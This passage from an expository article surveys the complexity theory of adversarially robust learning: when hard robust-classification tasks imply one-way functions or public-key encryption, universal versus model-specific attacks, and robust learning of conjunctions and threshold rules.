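| Lattice points with a trapdoor (LWE) | yes | yes | yes |
| Trapdoor generator with a code | yes, if N is public | yes | yes |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | no | yes | not by this method |
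| One-way permutation with a code | yes | no | not by this method |
| Random code with constant noise | yes | no | not by this method |
| Average-case hard function with a code | no | no | not by this method |

The percentages in the converse theorem alone would give weak encryption, because the recipient would read 90% of bits correctly and an eavesdropper up to 60%. Standard methods can widen this gap. The sender can split a bit into four random bits that add up to it modulo 2, and encrypt each under a separate key. The recipient then recovers the original bit about 70% of the time, and the eavesdropper about 50.1%. If the sender repeats this 51 times with fresh keys, the recipient can take a majority vote and be right about 99.9% of the time, while the eavesdropper stays below about 55%.

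Public sampling also matters in ordinary learning. Liu and colleagues study a problem in which a program generates labeled inputs and the learner must find a circuit that predicts the labels. If the learner sees only samples, the problem is hard exactly when one-way functions exist. If it also receives the program's code, the problem is hard exactly when public-key encryption exists. Both results concern worst-case hardness on instances that a fast program can produce from a description almost as short as the shortest possible one.

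For photographs, image generators roughly meet the first condition of Degwekar and colleagues. The second is harder to meet because, as they note, the task comes from nature. Nobody designs the distribution of cat and dog pictures together with a secret robust classifier. A hard natural task would therefore be more likely to yield one-way functions than public-key encryption.

### The optimistic reading

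Degwekar and colleagues would find it "very surprising" if natural tasks, such as classifying images, yielded public-key encryption or even one-way functions. They suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can probably learn one, and that researchers have not found that algorithm yet.

The theorem alone cannot establish this. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a hard natural task would not contradict their beliefs. It would still be surprising if the process of producing and altering photographs were itself a one-way function. The argument for surprise is stronger if the task yields public-key encryption. Liu and colleagues note that cryptographers know many candidate one-way functions but can build public-key encryption from only a handful of problems. They group these into number-theoretic problems, which quantum computers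 could solve, and various forms of solving noisy linear equations. A natural image task outside both groups would be a remarkable addition.

Some problems used in cryptography also arose outside it. Engineers studied decoding noisy codewords to make communication reliable, and mathematicians studied factoring long before anyone used it for encryption. A natural task could therefore be a source of one-way functions, though image recognition seems an unlikely source.

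It is also unclear how to apply the theorem to a single natural task. The formal definition of hardness concerns a family of tasks, so one would have to define a growing family of recognition tasks and show that they are hard on average.

### One adversary against every learner

The theorem requires a universal adversary, a single procedure P that works against every efficient learner. Real attacks are usually model-specific. A typical attack on a neural network calculates and applies the small input changes that would most increase that network's error, and these changes may differ for another network.

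Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that universality strengthens their hard tasks but weakens their converse. They do not know whether a hard task still yields one-way functions if the adversary may query the classifier before choosing a perturbation. The proof does not work in that case because each classifier R has its own pair of altered distributions. R fails on that pair, but another efficient classifier might separate it, so the pair need not be computationally indistinguishable.

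This leaves a gap in the win-win argument. If no one-way functions exist, then for each efficient attack P and each family of tasks that is easy to sample, some learner does nearly as well as the robust classifier on samples altered by P. But a different attack may still defeat the classifier that the learner outputs, so that classifier is not necessarily robust.

The distorted-text puzzles once common on websites were an attempt at a universal adversary, meant to be readable by people but not by any program. Networks trained on them learned to read them, although attacks tailored to a particular network still work. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2017 conjecture by Tramèr and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer between accurate but fragile models. Tramèr and colleagues found that this held only for models of the same class.

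Mixing model-specific attacks can sometimes produce a universal one. Suppose two bits of an input both equal its class, and the adversary may flip one bit. The adversary can flip the first bit to fool a classifier that reads only that bit, or the second to fool a classifier that reads only the second. Flipping one of the two at random works against both classifiers, because the bits are then 01 or 10 with equal probability in either class and carry no information about the class.

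The min-max theorem from game theory extends this idea. For any time limit T, it combines model-specific attacks into a single adversary that defeats every classifier that runs in at most T steps. But Degwekar and colleagues point out that this adversary's own running time is polynomial in T, which is not enough for a one-way function. If T is a million steps and the adversary needs T² steps, computing f takes about a trillion steps, yet f is guaranteed to be hard to invert only for programs limited to about a million steps. Cryptography needs functions that take much less time to compute than to invert.

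### Later results on attacks and cryptography

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* proves a different converse for attackers that can query the trained classifier. If adversarial examples exist more often than efficient attackers can find them, and the data are easy to sample, then one can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm can find a solution with noticeable probability. This is average-case hardness of NP, a weaker conclusion than the existence of one-way functions. The result also does not address the open question of Degwekar and colleagues, which concerns hard-to-learn defences rather than hard-to-find attacks.

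Głuch and colleagues come closer to that question. They measure computing power by circuit size, which roughly corresponds to running time. For any task learnable with circuits of size S, they prove that at least one of the following exists:

- **A defence.** A learner of size about S trains an accurate classifier that either answers a batch of queries with few errors or flags it as an attack. It resists attackers of size up to about √S, ignoring logarithmic factors.
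- **A watermark.** The owner trains a classifier and produces ordinary-looking queries that cause errors for anyone using it with a circuit of size up to about √S. Someone with a circuit of size S could train a new classifier and answer correctly.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker of size S produces ordinary-looking queries on which every defender of size S makes too many errors.

The watermark is model-specific, and again the attacker needs far more computation than the defenders it defeats. Of the three, Głuch and colleagues derive a cryptographic object only from the transferable attack, which is universal. Their theorem therefore does not show that model-specific attacks alone lead to cryptography, and whether they do appears to remain an open question in 2026.

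Their example of a transferable attack uses points on a circle, with a secret line through the centre dividing the two classes. Half the inputs are encrypted in a way that still allows computation on them. With a target error of 1%, the attacker learns the line approximately from the unencrypted points, chooses new points close to it, and encrypts them. Defenders cannot tell these from ordinary encrypted points. A defender with computing power below a limit proportional to 1/0.01² still misplaces the line by enough to get about 0.1% of all points wrong. Those errors cluster near the line, where the attacker's points lie, so the defender errs on about 10% of the encrypted queries. Half the queries are encrypted, so the overall error is about 5%, above the permitted 2%.

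The queries in these attacks must look like ordinary data but, unlike the perturbations in the converse theorem, do not have to lie close to any particular sample. Głuch and colleagues prove that any transferable attack yields two distributions that are far apart but hard for efficient algorithms to distinguish. They could not conclude that pseudorandom generators exist, because drawing from these distributions requires access to the task's data, which may be hard to generate.

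## How artificial the hard tasks are

In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues said their most important open question was whether a similar hardness result holds for natural data. This question is difficult to state because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like. It is easier to ask how much of the hardness would remain without each feature of the constructed tasks that seems unnatural.

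### Hard problems with an easy cue attached

The most obviously artificial feature is the giveaway coordinate. Without it, no efficient SQ learner could classify even the unaltered samples of the hidden-direction task, and no efficient learner of any kind could classify those of the pseudorandom-function task. A critic can therefore describe most of the separations as ordinary hard learning problems with an easy cue attached. On this view, the results are more about hard learning problems than about perturbations, since the adversary only has to delete the cue. Nakkiran's version spreads the cue over many pairs of coordinates, which makes it less conspicuous but does not answer the objection, because erasing the cue still leaves a function that no efficient program can predict.

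Experiments with images also seem to support the critic. In the constructed tasks, efficient learners barely beat chance, if at all, once the cue is gone. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 47% of altered test images, compared with 10% for guessing. A stronger attack might lower its accuracy, but the result suggests that learners find some robust signals in images.

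People also recognise slightly altered photographs without difficulty. If they learned to do this from experience in a reasonable time, an efficient learner for the task exists. People do rely on much more than labelled photographs, since they watch moving scenes, handle objects and inherit a visual system that evolved over a very long time. This extra information might be comparable to the key in the constructed tasks, which does not come from the samples either. But natural selection is also a search with limited resources, and it started without a key, so it seems unlikely to have found a signal as well hidden as a cryptographic one.

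### Clean codewords and mixed cues

The simple form of the objection does not apply to the LPN and LWE tasks. Degwekar and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of learning the two distributions from the difficulty of classifying robustly. Without an added coordinate, a learner in these tasks can classify unaltered samples perfectly and generate new ones, but it fails to classify samples after a few random flips.

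However, this depends on perfectly clean data. In the example with n = 3,600, the adversary flips 19 of 28,800 bits, or 0.07%. If the training and test samples already contained the same noise, Gaussian elimination would no longer work, and under the LPN assumption no efficient learner could classify the samples noticeably better than by guessing, even without an adversary. The easy cue in this task is that the equations hold exactly. This cue is part of the task rather than attached to it, but it is just as fragile as a giveaway bit. Photographs always contain some camera noise, and ordinary networks learn from them anyway, so the cues those networks use must be less fragile than an exact parity check.

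A different reply is that real data may mix several kinds of cue. Suppose that, in a ten-class collection, 41% of the images contain a robust signal that is easy to learn, while the other 59% contain only a fragile signal and a well-hidden robust one. Under attack, an efficient learner could classify the 41% correctly and would have to guess on the rest, which adds about 6 percentage points and brings the total to about 47%, the same as the CIFAR-10 result. A classifier that also used the hidden signal could reach 100%.

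This calculation shows that partial success under attack does not rule out a hard component, but it is not evidence of one, since too little data or a poor training method could produce the same 47%. People would also have to be using the hidden signal in the second group of images, which again raises the question of how they found it.

### Planted secrets and designed codes

Every task in this literature that has an efficient robust classifier has a secret, such as a set of directions, a key or a list of sparse checks. The tasks form a large family, one for each secret, because if there were only a single known pair of distributions, the learning algorithm could include its robust classifier.

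The secret in these tasks is also much harder to detect than it probably would be in natural data. In the hidden-direction task, both classes match a growing number of Gaussian moments along every secret direction. A feature that nobody designed this way would probably differ from a Gaussian at a much lower moment. For example, a feature that is present in 10% of images and absent in the rest, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, has a third moment of about 2.7, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. If many such features lay along independent directions, a learner could look for them by averaging products of three coordinates, and the number of such averages grows only like d³.

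Error-correcting codes add the redundancy that makes a robust classifier possible. Natural data are redundant too, since many pixels carry information about the same object, but a code places the samples unusually far apart. If it corrects m/8 flips in a string of m bits, any two encoded messages must differ in more than m/4 places, or 2,500 places for strings of 10,000 bits. This spacing removes help that a learner could get from a collection of photographs. Moving the camera slightly gives a new picture of the same object that may be close to the old one, so a learner can generalize from examples it has seen to others nearby.

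The learner can decode the samples as easily as anyone else, so the code is not what makes the task hard. The hidden-direction task has no designed code and gets its redundancy by repeating the signal in several directions. Codes therefore do not explain the separations in general, although the largest tolerances for bit strings depend on them.

### Data that an efficient process can produce

The task built from an average-case hard function uses data that no efficient process could produce. In most of the other tasks, someone who knows the secret can draw samples quickly, even where the learner cannot.

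If natural data come from efficient physical processes, that alone might make them easier to learn. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) studied this question for ordinary learning by comparing two versions of PAC learning. The usual version requires success on every input distribution, including those that take more than polynomial time to sample. The other requires success only on distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can generate from random bits.

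The difference can be very large. The proof uses an evasive set, which is a large set H of n-bit strings that efficient samplers mostly miss. A sampler can output a limited number of members of H that are stored in it, but otherwise it almost never produces a string in H. The proof then uses the class of all rules that answer 0 outside H and give arbitrary answers inside it.

- If the inputs may come from any distribution, they can be spread evenly over H. The label of one member then gives no information about the others, so a learner needs exponentially many examples.
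- If an efficient circuit generates the inputs, most of those that fall in H come from a short list. The learner can memorise the labels it has seen and answer 0 everywhere else.

For strings of 1,000 bits, H can contain 2^500 rules, and learning every rule would take at least about that many examples. This lower bound needs no unproven assumption, but the rules are too complex for any efficient program to evaluate. If a circuit with a million gates generates the data, about two billion examples are enough for an error of order 10%, ignoring constant factors.

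For rules that polynomial-size circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues need to assume that one-way functions exist and that some evasive sets have an efficient membership test, which is a new conjecture. Their rule is a pseudorandom function inside such a set H and 0 outside it. This rule is hard to learn in general but easy when an efficient process generates the data.

The conversion by Gourdeau and colleagues turns any hard PAC problem into a robust separation by repeating each bit and appending the label. Under the two assumptions, applying it to the rule just described would produce a task that is hard to learn robustly in general. But if an efficient process generated the task's data, a learner could obtain a robust classifier by taking the majority votes and memorising the labels of the strings in H. Some separations that the conversion produces may therefore depend on data that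 could never occur.

The pseudorandom-function, LPN and LWE tasks do not have this weakness, because efficient algorithms generate their data and the hardness proofs still apply. Samplable data can therefore make particular problems easier, but it does not make all learning easy if one-way functions exist.

Blanc and colleagues regard efficient sampling as only a minimum requirement for realistic data. They also show that the sampler's exact complexity can affect how many examples a learner needs. For any size s of at least n, a learner can identify some rules from polynomially many examples when circuits of size s generate the data, but needs exponentially many for the same rules when the circuits are larger by a factor of order n·log s. Natural images may be easier to learn from than the worst samplable case if the process that generates them is simple in some way that nobody has yet made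 precise.

### Robust learning of simple rules

Some simple rules that nobody designed to hide a secret are also hard to learn robustly, but others are not. Some of the hardness results are proved only for learners that are restricted in what they may output.

| Rule | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| AND of some input bits, uniform data, true labels | easy | easy up to order log n flips; too many examples needed beyond that |
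| Linear threshold, when a robust one exists | easy | easy |
| Linear threshold, with arbitrary errors in the labels | hard | hard |
| Quadratic threshold, when a robust one exists | easy | easy at a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log n); hard at the full radius if the output must be a quadratic threshold |

The first row, from Gourdeau and colleagues, concerns monotone conjunctions, which output 1 if every bit in some fixed set is 1. The learner sees uniformly random n-bit strings with their labels. Robustness is used in the true-label sense, so the classifier must agree with the true rule at every altered point.

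To see why many flips cause trouble, let n = 1,000 and take two conjunctions of 40 bits each that share no bits. Each outputs 1 on only one string in a trillion. A million examples will almost certainly all be labeled 0 under both rules, so the learner cannot tell which rule is true. Suppose the adversary may flip 20 bits. In about 56% of strings, at least 20 of the second rule's bits are already 1, and the adversary can flip the rest to 1. The second rule then outputs 1 and the first still outputs 0, so any classifier is wrong on the altered string under one of the two rules. The classifier's robust loss, averaged over the two rules, is therefore at least 28%.

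The same rules are easy to learn robustly when the adversary can flip only five bits. The adversary can make a 40-bit conjunction answer 1 only if at least 35 of its bits are already 1, which happens for about seven strings in ten million. The classifier that always answers 0 is therefore almost perfectly robust. Short conjunctions are easy because the learner can almost always recover the rule itself, by removing every bit that is ever 0 in the examples with the label 1. A conjunction of 10 bits answers 1 on about one string in a thousand, so 20,000 examples include about 20 with that label. A bit that does not belong to the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of being 1 in all 20. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the positive result to any distribution in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

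Some assumption of this kind is necessary under the true-label definition. If two bits always agree in the data, for instance, a learner cannot tell which one determines the class, and an adversary can exploit this by flipping one of them.

The limit for conjunctions is on data, not computing time. A learner that can ask for the label of any string finds the rule with n questions, by starting from all ones and setting one bit at a time to 0. The limit also depends on the definition of robust loss. With fixed labels, always answering 0 has an overall robust loss of one in a trillion for a 40-bit conjunction, whatever the radius. So although conjunctions are a natural example of robust learning being harder, they do not support the computational explanation of adversarial examples.

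### Linear and quadratic thresholds

For linear rules, the barrier disappears when a robust linear rule exists. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, proved this for a wide range of perturbations. Write a linear rule as the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, with labels y = ±1. If an adversary may change every coordinate by ε, the rule withstands all changes to a sample exactly when

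y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is again the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is easy to check, and if the condition fails, the worst change is easy to find, because each coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction hurts more.

The learner uses these checks to search for w. If two weight vectors are correct on every altered example, so is any average of them, so the correct vectors form a convex set. The ellipsoid method starts with a region that contains this set and tests the vector at the region's centre. If that vector misclassifies an altered example, the example also rules out every vector on one side of a plane, and the learner continues with a smaller region. The number of tests grows like d²b, where b is the number of bits needed to write the solution and the data.

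The method requires a program that recognises allowed alterations and, for any other point, finds a plane separating it from them. The set of alterations need not be convex, because a linear rule that is correct on a set of points is also correct on every average of them. Montasser and colleagues also give an efficient learner for data in which each label is wrong independently with a fixed probability below 1/2, for alterations measured in any ℓp norm.

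If label errors can be arbitrary, even ordinary learning of linear rules is intractable. For this setting with perturbations of Euclidean length γ, Montasser and colleagues report a 2019 result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi that the complexity of proper learning is exponential in 1/γ. The result applies only to proper learners, which must output a linear rule.

These positive results do not conflict with the hidden-direction task, where the accurate rule is linear but the robust one is not. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) presents the work on linear rules as a first step and says the computational side of robust learning is less well understood than the statistical side.

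Quadratic thresholds, which output the sign of a polynomial of degree 2, are the next simplest case. Without an adversary, they are no harder than linear rules, since a learner can treat every product of two coordinates as a new coordinate. But checking robustness is much harder. In a linear rule, the adversary can choose the best change for each coordinate separately. In a quadratic rule, the choices interact. Suppose the adversary wants to maximise

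−z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ − z₂z₃,

with each z between −1 and 1. Each term is largest when its two numbers have opposite signs, but among three numbers at least two have the same sign or one is 0. The maximum is 1, not 3. With n coordinates, there are 2^n combinations of signs, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, get around this by accepting a smaller radius. Their algorithm replaces each number with a vector of length at most 1 and each product with an inner product, which gives a relaxed problem that can be solved in polynomial time. In the example, three vectors at angles of 120 degrees give 1.5, an upper bound on the true maximum. The algorithm then turns the vectors back into numbers by taking their inner products with a random Gaussian vector. The resulting change achieves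 the relaxed value on average, but some coordinates exceed the limit of 1. The largest of n coordinates is typically about √(2 ln n), or 3.7 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

A learner can use this procedure just as it uses the exact check for linear rules. If some quadratic threshold is perfectly robust at radius ε, the learner efficiently finds one whose robust error is as small as desired at a radius of order ε/√(log n). Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, no efficient learner can always find a quadratic threshold with robust error below 1/4 at the full radius, so some loss of radius is unavoidable. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, the necessary loss grows at least as fast as a small power of log n.

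This separation uses neither a giveaway coordinate nor a cryptographic key, but its data are still artificial because the proof chooses about n² labelled points that force any accurate quadratic threshold to be close to one particular polynomial. More importantly, the theorem covers only learners that output a quadratic threshold, so an efficient learner might still find a robust classifier of another form, such as a neural network. The cryptographic tasks rule out every efficient learner, whatever it outputs, but Awasthi and colleagues point out that these tasks leave open whether natural classes of rules are robustly learnable without any loss of radius.

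Efficient learners also lose less robustness with quadratic thresholds than in the cryptographic tasks. With quadratic thresholds, the radius they can achieve shrinks by a factor that grows very slowly with n, whereas in the pseudorandom-function task they cannot find a classifier that tolerates even a single flip.

Checking a ball of altered points is hard in real networks too. Awasthi and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, then attacked it with a standard gradient-based method. On 800 images where that attack failed, a method based on the same kind of relaxation found adversarial examples for 244, taking about 200 seconds per attempt. The failure of an attack on an image is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust there.

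### Fragile networks on easy data

Training can produce fragile networks even when robust classification is easy. Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro proved in 2023 that this happens for data in well-separated clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. They studied gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on two-layer ReLU networks. The trained networks classify new samples accurately but are vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

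A linear rule gives a rough idea of how this can happen. Suppose there are k clusters with perpendicular centres of length √d, half of them in each class, and ignore the spread within each cluster. The rule adds up the centres of one class, subtracts those of the other, and classifies a point by the sign of its inner product with the resulting vector. It is right at every centre, but because it combines all the clusters, a change of length just over √(d/k) along that vector's direction can change its answer. Choosing the class of the nearest centre tolerates changes of length up to √(d/2). With d = 10,000 and k = 100, these lengths are 10 and about 71.

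A learner can find the nearest-centre rule quickly by grouping the examples into clusters and averaging each one. The fragility here comes from a particular training method, and changing the method removes it. A trained network's fragility alone is therefore not evidence that its task resembles the cryptographic ones.
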